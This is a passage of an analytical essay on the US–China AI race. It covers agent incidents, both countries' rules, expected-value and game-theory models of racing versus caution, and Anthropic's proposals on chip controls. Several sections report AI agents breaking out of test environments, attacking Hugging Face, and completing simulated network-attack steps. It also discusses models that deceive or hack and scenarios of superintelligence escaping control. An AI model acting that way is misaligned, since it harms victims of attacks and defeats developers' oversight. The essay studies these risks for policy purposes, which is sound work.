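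There is good evidence that American agents are more capable of causing damage. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. The two most reliable American models finished the whole attack in six and seven out of ten attempts, while K3 did so in one. A weaker agent that tried to break into a real company would fail more often, perhaps without anyone noticing. American labs also have far more chips to run agents on.

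In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew that it was responsible, so openness explains less of the case than one might expect. If a Chinese lab's agents had broken into an American company, the victim would probably have announced it too, although it might not have known whom to blame. An incident inside a Chinese lab, or at another Chinese company, could much more easily stay secret. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Chinese officials have also punished people for sharing bad news. In January 2020, Wuhan police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19.

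Greater ability doesn't excuse the American labs, however. Anthropic set up its tests incorrectly. OpenAI failed to keep its agents apart and didn't realise for about a week that they had attacked Hugging Face. These are failures of ordinary security, and a lab with more powerful agents needs better security. Before the attack, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that OpenAI staff used a model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work, so the experts had already identified the period before release as a weak point.

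American agents are more capable and more widely used, which probably explains most of the difference between the countries. It should be possible to check this in early 2027. If Chinese models are about six months behind, Chinese labs will by then be running agents as capable as the American agents of July 2026. A series of incidents then would suggest that capability was the main cause. If there are none, Chinese labs may be more careful, running fewer agents, or hiding failures. Reports from victims outside China would help distinguish between these explanations.

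### What the rules cover

China has more binding national rules on AI than the United States, but they mostly cover what AI shows to the public. Since 2023, companies that offer the public a chatbot or other generative AI that could influence opinion have had to assess its security and register it with the authorities. The technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". A model has to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. This focus on public content helps explain why Chinese models can be strict about politics but lax about hacking.

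Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, pictures, sound and video with a visible notice and a hidden marker in the file. Rules on human-like AI took effect in July 2026. The draft targeted emotional dependence, manipulation and risks to children, and the final version bans AI partners for minors, as Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports.

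These rules would do little about an agent that broke out of a test inside a lab, because the registration rules exempt models that a company is still developing and hasn't offered to the public. A lot of China's strict AI regulation is also censorship. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals remain central to how China treats AI safety, so a "safe" model may be one that protects the Party from Chinese citizens.

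Loss of control appears in Chinese guidance and research more often than it used to. State media mentioned it after a study session of the top leadership in early 2026, and Concordia AI reports that China's AI regulator raised it in September. A standards body's report on AI agents includes limits on their autonomy and ways for people to intervene, and proposes eight new standards, but it concentrates on everyday problems such as leaked data. In the spring, state agencies issued several warnings about OpenClaw, a popular program that lets AI operate a user's computer. One was the spy ministry's "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the program's mascot, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

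Chinese experts disagree about how urgent the problem is. Zhou Bowen, who chairs a new group on AI safety standards, has called for anticipating frontier risks. But the think tank that tested the coding models ranked loss of control through AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term.

American state laws deal with loss of control more directly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, including a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. It also requires them to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. The agents of 2026 went wrong during this kind of internal use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, makes developers report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits.

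These laws mostly require companies to write, publish and follow a plan. They don't set a safety standard that a model must meet before a company may train or release it, and the labs have been weakening the voluntary promises that might have filled that gap. Washington can still stop a release. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its new Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. But the order covered only that model and relied on export-control powers, which Congress intended for foreign trade.

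The Chinese government faces fewer checks than the American government and could probably impose strict rules to prevent loss of control over AI faster, but it hasn't done so yet. American law comes closer to addressing loss of control, but a lab could comply with most of it and still run dangerous tests.

### If nobody can control it

Today a person can usually switch off an agent that misbehaves, so the developer's skill and honesty matter a great deal. Both might stop mattering after the launch of a superintelligence that resisted correction. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a superintelligence outside human control might end up above every state. Its developer's nationality would then make no difference to the people living under it, because its engineers could not control it, whether they had trained it to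 respect democracy or the Chinese Communist Party.

Nationality could still affect how likely a loss of control is. Suppose an American lab has a 75% chance of building superintelligence first and a 10% chance of losing control of it if it does, while a Chinese lab has a 25% chance of being first and a 20% chance of losing control. The American lab then contributes 7.5 percentage points of risk and the Chinese lab contributes five. The American lab is the bigger danger, despite being half as likely to lose control of a superintelligence it builds, because it is three times as likely to build one first.

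On the same invented figures, control would fail 20% of the time if China were certain to be first and 10% if America were, so a Chinese lead would add ten percentage points of risk. In the earlier example, hurrying was worthwhile only if a Chinese lead was more than a fifth as bad as the catastrophe. The added risk alone would make it a tenth as bad, which is half of that threshold. This is the best safety argument for keeping America ahead. Hurrying might also make American labs more careless, but that question is part of the case for and against racing.

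The evidence for a gap as large as ten points is weak, though. Jailbreak tests measure how well a company stops people from misusing today's models, which is a different skill from controlling something more capable than its makers. No company got better than a D+ in the area of the index that covers such control. The CCP might also be more cautious than American companies, although nothing in China's binding rules shows that yet.

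If both countries are very likely to lose control, the other differences between them matter less as well. Let p be the chance of losing control, the same for both, and let D be how much worse a Chinese lead would be in a world where people stay in charge. The expected advantage of an American lead is

(1 − p) × D

If p is 10%, 90% of the advantage remains, but if p is 90%, only 10% does. In that case, someone who cares deeply about freedom from the CCP would have more to gain from lowering p than from making sure that America builds superintelligence first.

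## When does fear of a rival justify developing AI faster?

A government that fears both the CCP and losing control of AI has to decide how much of one danger it will accept to reduce the other. The two dangers interact, because a lead does not help a country that then loses control of its AI. The earlier test for hurrying, s × D > r × L, treated them as separate.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define racing as making speed the main aim of AI policy in order to get AGI before anyone else. A racing government avoids rules that might slow its own labs and tries to slow its rival's labs. A cautious government may also compete hard, but it accepts some delay to make its systems safer.

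### Racing and caution in numbers

Let an outcome in which America leads and people keep control of AI be worth 1, and let loss of control be worth 0. An outcome in which China leads and people keep control is worth v. Let p be the chance that America leads. Let a be the chance of losing control if America leads, and c the chance if China does. (These letters had other meanings in earlier formulas.) The expected value, which is the average of the outcomes weighted by how likely each one is, is then

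p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − c)v

Suppose, for illustration, that racing gives America a 90% chance of leading, with a 20% risk of losing control whoever leads. Caution lowers America's chance of leading to 70% and the risk of losing control to 10%. Racing is then worth 0.72 + 0.08v and caution 0.63 + 0.27v.

| Value of a Chinese-led outcome under control (v) | Racing | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as good as an American-led one) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
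| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.765 |
| 0 (as bad as losing control) | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| −1 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

Racing is better only if v is below about 0.47. Someone who thinks a Chinese-led future would be 60% as good as an American-led one (v = 0.6) sees a Chinese lead as a disaster, but should still choose caution. The three invented examples of lasting Chinese control in the earlier section correspond to v of about 0.96, 0.22 and 0.8, so racing would be better only in the second.

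Close to the threshold, even a small factor could change the answer. At v = 0.5, the two policies are only 0.005 apart, and the formula leaves out the benefits of getting AGI sooner, such as earlier cures for diseases. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count those benefits among the main arguments for racing.

At v = 0, a Chinese lead is as bad as losing control. Caution is then worth 0.63 and racing is worth 0.9(1 − a), so racing is the better choice only while its accident risk is below 30%. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". An official who puts v at zero could use this formula to defend a 25% risk. But people in Brazil or Nigeria would bear that risk too, and many of them would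 put v much higher.

Some people would put v below zero because they think a permanent police state would be worse than no future. At v = −1, racing is the better choice until its accident risk reaches 55%. But a negative v also oddly implies that an accident in a Chinese lab would be a benefit. If c under caution rises from 10% to 30%, the value of caution rises from 0.36 to 0.42, because losing control replaces an outcome worth −1 with one worth 0. People who put v below zero may not accept that implication.

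The answer also changes if Chinese labs are more accident-prone. If v is again 0.5, a is still 20% for racing and 10% for caution, and c is 30% in both cases, racing wins narrowly, by 0.755 to 0.735. Because a Chinese lead now carries a higher risk of an accident than an American one, racing can be the better choice even for somebody who would choose caution if the two countries were equally careful. But in this example a Chinese lab is three times as likely as a cautious American one to lose control, and the evidence for a gap that large is weak.

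### Where the extra risk comes from

Nobody has measured how much racing adds to the chance of losing control, so the jump from 10% to 20% is a guess. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to expect some increase. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities lose most of their value if nobody is willing to stop when a model fails them. Legislatures also can't deliberate ten times faster to keep up with AI research.

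The main reply is that safety researchers need powerful models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI development would also slow safety research. This is a good reason to doubt that a year's delay produces a full year of extra safety progress. But the argument applies mostly to the technical problem of making AI do what its developers intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a perfectly obedient AI could still help a dictator, provoke a war, or gradually take over so many decisions that people no longer run their own societies.

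The benefit of racing is just as uncertain, because China may respond. Suppose China tries to keep up, so that racing raises America's chance of leading to only 80% instead of 90%. Then racing is worthwhile only if v is below 0.09. If China completely matches the American effort, America doubles the accident risk while its chance of leading stays at 70%.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), is the best-known model of how rivalry makes developers careless. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. For example, a team with skill 0.8 and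 safety 0.5 loses to a team with skill 0.6 and safety 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e is the team's enmity towards the rival. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, while if e = 1, it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster. So 1 − e corresponds to v above.

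Consider two teams that know each other's skill, with the better one ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. The follower gains by doing this if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > Δ/e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, the follower would be tempted to reduce its own safety in order to win. With a lead of 0.3 and total enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe. A bigger lead also makes the leader safer, which is why some people want a lead that they can use to improve safety.

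More teams usually mean a closer race. If skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1), which is a third for two teams and a sixth for five. With total enmity, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. So an American government concerned about this effect should worry about the rivalry between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as the one with China. The danger is lower if differences in skill matter much more than cutting corners, because the best team is then usually too far ahead to catch.

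Armstrong and his co-authors also found that knowing more about the competition can make a disaster more likely. If two totally hostile teams know neither team's skill, both choose safety of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. When they know both teams' skill, the chance averages 67%. A team that knows the race is close knows that a small cut in safety will decide it, whereas a team that knows nothing has to weigh the small chance that the cut will matter against the extra danger in all the cases where it would have won anyway. Teams that know they are far ahead can take more care, but on average this doesn't make up for the added danger in close races.

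*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on whether speed is dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the worst danger is a long period in which governments can't tell what their rivals' AI can do and might start a war by mistake. A fast, open race could shorten that period. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the problem, because companies and countries are already cutting corners to keep up. Both could be right, since more openness between the United States and China about their progress might make a war less likely and an accident more likely. Sharing safety methods with a rival wouldn't have the same drawback as telling it how close the race is.

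The 2016 model is very simple. It assumes that the winner takes everything, each team decides once, and everybody judges the risks correctly. It also assumes that the teams are trying to win, so it can't explain when two countries would choose to race.

### Two games that look alike

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models two countries that decide at the same moment whether to develop AI at a normal pace or to accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risks. One country gets AGI first, and the other adopts it later and benefits less. AGI is riskier if it comes from the accelerated approach.

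Some invented numbers show how this works. Say that being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 2. Two countries that go at the same pace have an equal chance of being first, and a country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance. If an accelerating country builds the AGI, both countries pay a cost for the extra risk. With a cost of 2, the average results are:

| | China keeps to a normal pace | China accelerates |
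|---|---|---|
| **America keeps to a normal pace** | America 6, China 6 | America 2, China 6.8 |
| **America accelerates** | America 6.8, China 2 | America 4, China 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. America does better by accelerating whatever China does. If China holds back, America gets 6.8 by accelerating instead of 6, and if China accelerates, America gets 4 instead of 2. China is in the same position, so both accelerate and get 4, although both would have got 6 by holding back. A promise to hold back is worthless unless somebody can detect and punish cheating, because each country gains by breaking it.

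With a cost of 5, the same countries face a different problem:

| | China keeps to a normal pace | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **America keeps to a normal pace** | America 6, China 6 | America −0.4, China 4.4 |
| **America accelerates** | America 4.4, China −0.4 | America 1, China 1 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. If China holds back, America should too, because the added risk of accelerating would outweigh the benefit of moving faster. America should accelerate only if it expects China to. With these numbers, it should hold back as long as it thinks there is at least about an even chance that China will do the same. The two countries can still end up racing, but only out of mistrust, and credible information about each other's plans could be enough to stop them.

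One game changes into the other at a cost of 3, even though being first is worth 8 more than being second. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first by only 30 percentage points, so its expected gain is much smaller than 8. Above a cost of 12, a country should hold back even if its rival accelerates. Max Tegmark, whom Mateusz quotes, thinks the real contest is like this and calls it a "suicide race".

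Abraham and colleagues similarly conclude that countries tend to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the risks they perceive. If the perceived risks are greater, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper by Root (2026), also finds that risks that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, could create conditions for cooperation.

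People who say that America has to race because China will race anyway are usually describing a prisoner's dilemma, as *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show that the race is an assurance game. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. They lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the danger of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation could reduce many of the risks and make war less likely.

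The last of these changes matters most. Without it, a country that races never does worse than one that holds back, and it does better if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers, but that order depends on how much the two governments could gain by working together. They don't estimate how likely the necessary cooperation is. So they show what would make restraint sensible for a self-interested country, but not that America and China are already in that position.

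The two governments might disagree about how dangerous it is to accelerate. Suppose Washington rates the danger at 5 and Beijing rates it at 2. Beijing will accelerate whatever Washington does. Washington, knowing this, does better by accelerating too (a payoff of 1 instead of −0.4), even though its estimate of the danger is correct. The same is true if the countries are swapped. A government that takes the risk seriously therefore has a selfish reason to convince its rival of the danger, and sharing evidence of an alarming accident might do more good than another promise of restraint.

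Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubted in 2025 that an all-out race had begun, because governments were spending little on frontier models, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and many of the best models had open weights. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues added that Washington had repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. Some of this evidence is weakening, since Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models closed and Washington tightened its rules on remote access to chips in November. But both countries still have something to lose by starting a full race.

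### Would the winner dominate everyone?

How much a country gains by being first depends on whether its lead can become a decisive strategic advantage. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT appeared, it became popular in American policy circles to think that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever got it first. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin finds that Washington's present strategy is also based on the belief that the race will have a permanent winner.

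The case for this belief begins with AI that does AI research. If such AI made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old speed. The leader could use that progress to find its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, build a missile defence that nothing could get through, or disable its rival's command systems by hacking. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps scaling without an agreement to slow down. They also think the amount of engineering that AI coding agents already do may be an early stage of this process. It would be foolish to rule out a decisive advantage, but there are three serious obstacles to getting one.

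One problem is that a rival could copy the leader's AI. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, notes that Chinese labs are behind but "not by years". He expects them to follow closely if an American lab builds a superintelligence, so the American advantage would have to be decisive almost immediately. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes his comparison with the atomic bomb, which America could not keep to itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a rival could steal the leading model. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, and only level five would keep out a determined major power.

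Theft would help China less than this suggests, because China has far fewer chips to run a stolen model on. If the leader's AI was improving very quickly, a stolen copy would also soon be out of date. China would have to steal repeatedly, or learn to improve the model as fast as its makers did. The risk of copying is therefore a strong objection if AI progresses at roughly its present speed, but a weaker one if progress suddenly accelerates.

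Putting new technology to use is another obstacle. An AI might design an excellent drone within hours, but people still have to find the materials, build the factory, train the crews and learn how the drone fails in bad weather. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who found that countries have generally been slow to turn general-purpose technologies such as electricity into military power. Wang thinks America would gain more by building power stations, reviving its factories and getting ordinary companies to use AI. If he is right, the country with the best model could easily lose to one with better factories, and racing to build the best model would be a poor way for America to protect itself. This obstacle matters least in hacking, where an attacker can use a new tool as soon as it works.

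The hardest obstacle is probably nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that AGI won't let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or block every missile it fires back. The rival can use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its command systems off the internet and find other ways to deliver a bomb. The attacker can't rehearse the attack under real conditions, and it has to work perfectly the first time. Suppose an attack had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and that each success or failure was independent of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 would be

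0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

So even extremely effective weapons would leave a 63% chance that at least one launcher survived, and that launcher might destroy a city. An attack on the command system might work better, because one success could disable every launcher at once. This is presumably why Fearon stresses keeping such systems off the internet.

Rendall and colleagues reply that Fearon is too quick to dismiss superintelligence on the grounds that nobody can describe what it would do. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, but they still killed people. This is a fair objection to being certain that Fearon is right, but it doesn't give America reason to expect that it could disarm China. It also gives Chinese leaders no reason to feel safe. They may fear a disarming attack that would never have worked, and that fear could lead them to attack first.

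A country could also have an enormous advantage and decide not to use it, or use it and fail. Mateusz notes that America was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but did not get what it wanted in any of them. In the 1950s it was ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons and didn't attack Moscow. He concludes that racing for an advantage is pointless if America wouldn't use it. That overlooks the defensive reason for racing, which is to stop China from getting the advantage. But his examples do show that an American lead might not end the contest.

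### The trouble with a sudden leap

The faster AI improves, the more decisive a lead would be and the less likely anybody is to stay in control. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that no country came to rule the others by "winning" a race for electricity, cars or computers. Edison and Ford got rich, but every developed country now has their inventions. Alexander compares AI to the stealth bomber rather than to nuclear weapons, because a country two years behind in AI still has a slightly worse version, while a country without nuclear weapons has nothing like them.

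Alexander makes an exception for a sudden leap. If AI could improve itself fast enough, a six-month Chinese lead could give China fusion power and starships overnight, and that would make the race real. But the developers would have no time to find and fix the faults in each version before the next one replaced it, so they probably wouldn't control the result. Alexander complains that people treat AI as an ordinary technology when they discuss safety and as a world-changing one when they discuss China.

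Alexander wrote this before GPT-5, and he doubted that a sudden leap would happen. The growing use of AI in AI research now makes that doubt seem less justified. His reasoning is stronger, though not conclusive, because progress might be fast enough to give the leader a large advantage over several months but slow enough for careful engineers to keep up. Anyone who wants to race because a lead would be decisive has to believe that progress will be roughly this fast and that engineers will be careful enough while racing.

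The earlier formula can show how much depends on this. Let q be the chance that a lead turns into a decisive advantage. Assume for the moment that a Chinese lead which isn't decisive would do no harm, so the outcome is worth 1. The average value of a Chinese-led outcome is then

qv + (1 − q)

With the original figures for racing and caution, racing is the better choice only if this average is below 0.47. Even if decisive Chinese control would be as bad as losing control (v = 0), the chance of a decisive advantage (q) has to be more than 53%, so a one-in-three chance isn't enough. If decisive Chinese control would be worse than losing control, with v = −1, a chance of just over 26% is enough.

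### What a temporary lead is worth

The strongest reply from people who want to race is that a Chinese lead could do a lot of harm without being decisive. Prasad and Welch describe "indefinite" races, such as the naval race before the First World War, which have no finish line but in which even a brief lag is dangerous. Dario Amodei similarly wrote in 2024 that democracies should seek a clear advantage in AI, "even just a temporary one". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't really answer this argument. They count a contest as a race to AGI only if the winner could dominate the others, and say losing is much less frightening if the loser can catch up.

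History gives the reply some support. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute accepts that coming second in the nuclear race made less difference during the Cold War, but he argues that the Second World War would have ended differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. A lead of a few months can matter a great deal during a war. A country that was briefly much better at hacking might shut down its enemy's ports and power stations before the enemy developed the same tools.

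Prasad and Welch also argue that powerful AI could make China's economy keep pulling further ahead. They point to the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making tanks and planes, and the Allies eventually overwhelmed enemies who had started with better weapons. The size of this danger depends on how long the lead lasts. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and AI raises one country's growth from 3% to 10% a year. After ten years, its economy will be almost twice the size of the other. But if the second country gets the same AI after one year and grows just as fast from then on, the first will stay only about 7% ahead. The gap will keep growing only if the second country can't copy the technology or can't adapt to it.

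A temporary lead is worth something, but it is hard to decide how much danger to accept for it. Suppose a temporary Chinese lead would bring a 10% chance of a war that killed 100 million people, or ten million deaths on average. If racing makes such a lead 20 percentage points less likely, as in the first example, it saves two million lives on average. An accident that killed all eight billion people would cancel that benefit if racing raised its probability by just one in 4,000. This leaves out the value of freedom, which would strengthen the case for racing, and the value of future generations, which would weaken it. But the accident is so much worse than the war that even a small increase in its probability would outweigh the benefit of racing.

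The answer is different if the worst accident is limited. A rushed drone might hit the wrong target, and a rushed program for defending power stations might cause a blackout. These harms are serious, but a government could reasonably accept some risk of them to avoid being helpless in a war. The argument from temporary advantage is therefore a good reason to hurry with cyber defence, drones and the ordinary use of AI in industry, but a much weaker reason to hurry with systems that might escape human control.

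America could also make a temporary Chinese lead less harmful. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose this as an alternative to winning the race or slowing it down. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, whoever gets AGI first. In the war example, defences that halved the expected deaths would also halve the benefit of racing, so the accident risk worth taking would fall from one in 4,000 to one in 8,000. Unlike a faster race, better defences for power stations would also help against an attack by an escaped American AI.

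## Can a lead over China be used to make AI safer?

A country that is ahead in AI can slow down for a while and test its systems properly without falling behind. Some people who fear both the CCP and losing control of AI therefore want America to build a wide lead over China, then give up part of that lead to develop AI more cautiously.

### From Aschenbrenner to Anthropic

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, partly because robot factories could produce "millions of missile interceptors; billions of drones". He wanted America to get there first with a comfortable lead. A two-year lead would let it spend extra months on safety at the most dangerous stage, he argued, while a two-month lead would leave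 no time to spare.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025 that if America was two years ahead, perhaps it could use six months of that lead to make sure its AI was safe. He accepted that China would overtake America if America simply slowed itself down with regulation, so he wanted export controls to create the lead first. He also admitted that the plan "may be futile".

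Anthropic's *2028* paper, published in May 2026, describes two futures. In the first, Washington has closed the gaps in its chip controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's in 2028. In the second, Washington has left the gaps open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese industry and security agencies use them more widely than Americans use theirs, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap AI across much of the world. To reach the first future, Anthropic asks Washington to restrict China's access to smuggled chips, rented chips and chipmaking equipment, act against distillation, and promote exports of American AI.

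Safety is one of Anthropic's reasons for wanting a lead over China. It thinks that in a close race companies would skip tests and governments would be afraid to regulate. But it says only that a long lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms. It doesn't say American labs would slow down, so in May the company was asking for the lead without promising to give up any of it for safety.

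Over the summer, Anthropic moved towards giving up some of the lead over China for safety. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes June proposals for compulsory outside testing and an agency that could block dangerous models. Fudan University has summarised another Anthropic proposal, for the leading labs to slow or pause training together under strict conditions. In September, Amodei explicitly called for slower progress.

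### What Amodei asks for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers could use a pause to study these behaviors. He thinks "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. He worries that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

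Amodei would let companies keep training models, but he wants each frontier lab to admit outside evaluators with much the same access as employees. They would check how the lab trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic has committed to this and begun doing it. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the evaluators may publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from redactions for reasons such as security and commercial secrecy. Amodei likens them to the supervisors who sit inside banks. In *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha replies that a bank examiner works for the supervisor, not the bank. He adds that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has pointed out that METR, the group Amodei gives as an example, shares investors and staff with Anthropic.

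Amodei wants Washington to regulate every American frontier lab, so that no company loses business by being careful. He also wants it to grant an antitrust waiver, because rivals that agree to slow down together may break competition law. Parekh reports that he prefers "checkpoints" to limits on training compute, which labs could evade more easily. For example, if a model could break out of the sealed environments in which labs test it, the company would need to have the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) certified before release. In the November follow-up, Amodei outlined a five-part law that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.

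Amodei discusses four possible agreements with Beijing. He considers a ban on using AI for biological weapons feasible. He expects shared testing before release to be hard to enforce, thinks a joint limit on how fast AI improves itself is barely possible, and calls a full pause unlikely any time soon.

The plan depends on chip controls. Amodei says that if American labs slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pass them. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to crack down on smuggling, remote access, distillation and theft of model weights.

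Amodei, as quoted by Bauschard, fears a Chinese lead for two reasons. Chinese projects could dominate democracies militarily, and they would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". The second reason is hard to reconcile with the attack on Hugging Face, which was an American company's failure and one of his main reasons for slowing down. Bauschard also objects that Amodei treats AI as something that may escape human control when he writes about safety, but as an obedient weapon when he writes about China. Both could happen at different stages, but Amodei would have to explain why China would keep control long enough to dominate anyone.

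### How far chip controls could stretch the lead

Extra compute buys less and less additional lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses estimates from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It calculates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad, and that this should put them about 13 months ahead. Each further step in ability requires multiplying compute, not just adding a fixed amount. If R is the ratio of American to Chinese compute, then roughly

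lead in months = 13 × log R / log 16

Halving China's compute would double R to 32 and add only a little over three months to the lead. A 24-month lead, the top of Anthropic's range, would require an R of about 170.

ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its labs didn't learn from American ones. The actual lead is about half that. ChinaTalk calls this learning "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Besides copying answers and methods, a lab that stays a few months behind can buy the same training data later for much less. The Institute for Progress thinks distillation alone gains China about 6.5 months.

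That is already within Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months. On the formula above, stopping distillation would have the same effect as quadrupling the compute ratio, so America has more to gain from it than from another modest tightening of the chip rules. But distillation is hard to stop completely. A lab can hide its model's reasoning, but it still has to show programming customers the code the model writes. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways round them.

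The formula is based on past progress, but Anthropic expects compute to matter more in future. If AI does most of the research, a lab with more chips can run more AI researchers, and its lead may grow by itself. A 24-month lead would then be easier to get, but progress would also be much faster, so more new and poorly understood models would appear in each month of the lead.

### What caution would cost

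Scott Alexander argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten) that safety rules would have too small an effect to change who wins. He estimates that America has ten times as much compute as China and that this gives it a lead of one to two years.

His estimate makes it possible to convert the cost of testing into time. Suppose the rules made a lab spend 1% of its compute on safety tests instead of training. It would fall back by

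(12 to 24 months) × log₁₀(1/0.99) = 0.05 to 0.1 months

which is between one and a half and a little over three days, or less than 2% of a six-month lead. If tests took 10% of its compute, the lab would lose two to five weeks. In money, 1% would be $10 million a year for a company that spent $1 billion on AI research, which is one of the thresholds at which Anthropic's proposed rules would start to apply. Alexander even thinks the overall effect of safety rules could be positive. One way this might happen is if the rules required better security, because thieves would then find it harder to take American models to China.

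Waiting for test results can set a lab back more than running the tests. A lab that stood idle while outsiders examined its latest model for a month would lose a month of work. Normally, though, it would keep training the next model, so only the release would be late. ChinaTalk adds that if American labs held every model back for six more months, Chinese labs would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change. The delay would hurt American customers, however, including people who wanted the new models to defend their networks.

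Alexander's argument works much better for testing rules than for Amodei's extra year or two. Critics of any slowdown have their best case against that extra time. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes Sacks as saying that America is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". If America worked at half speed for a year while China kept going at full speed, America would lose six months of its lead.

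The main reply is that China would slow down too, because it would have less to copy. Let L be the lead in months and x the fraction by which America cuts its speed, for T months. Let f be the fraction of that slowdown that passes on to China. The remaining lead is then

L − xT(1 − f)

The table assumes a lead of seven months and an America that works at half speed. The values of f are invented.

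| Share of the slowdown that passes to China (f) | Lead after one year | Time until China draws level |
|---|---|---|
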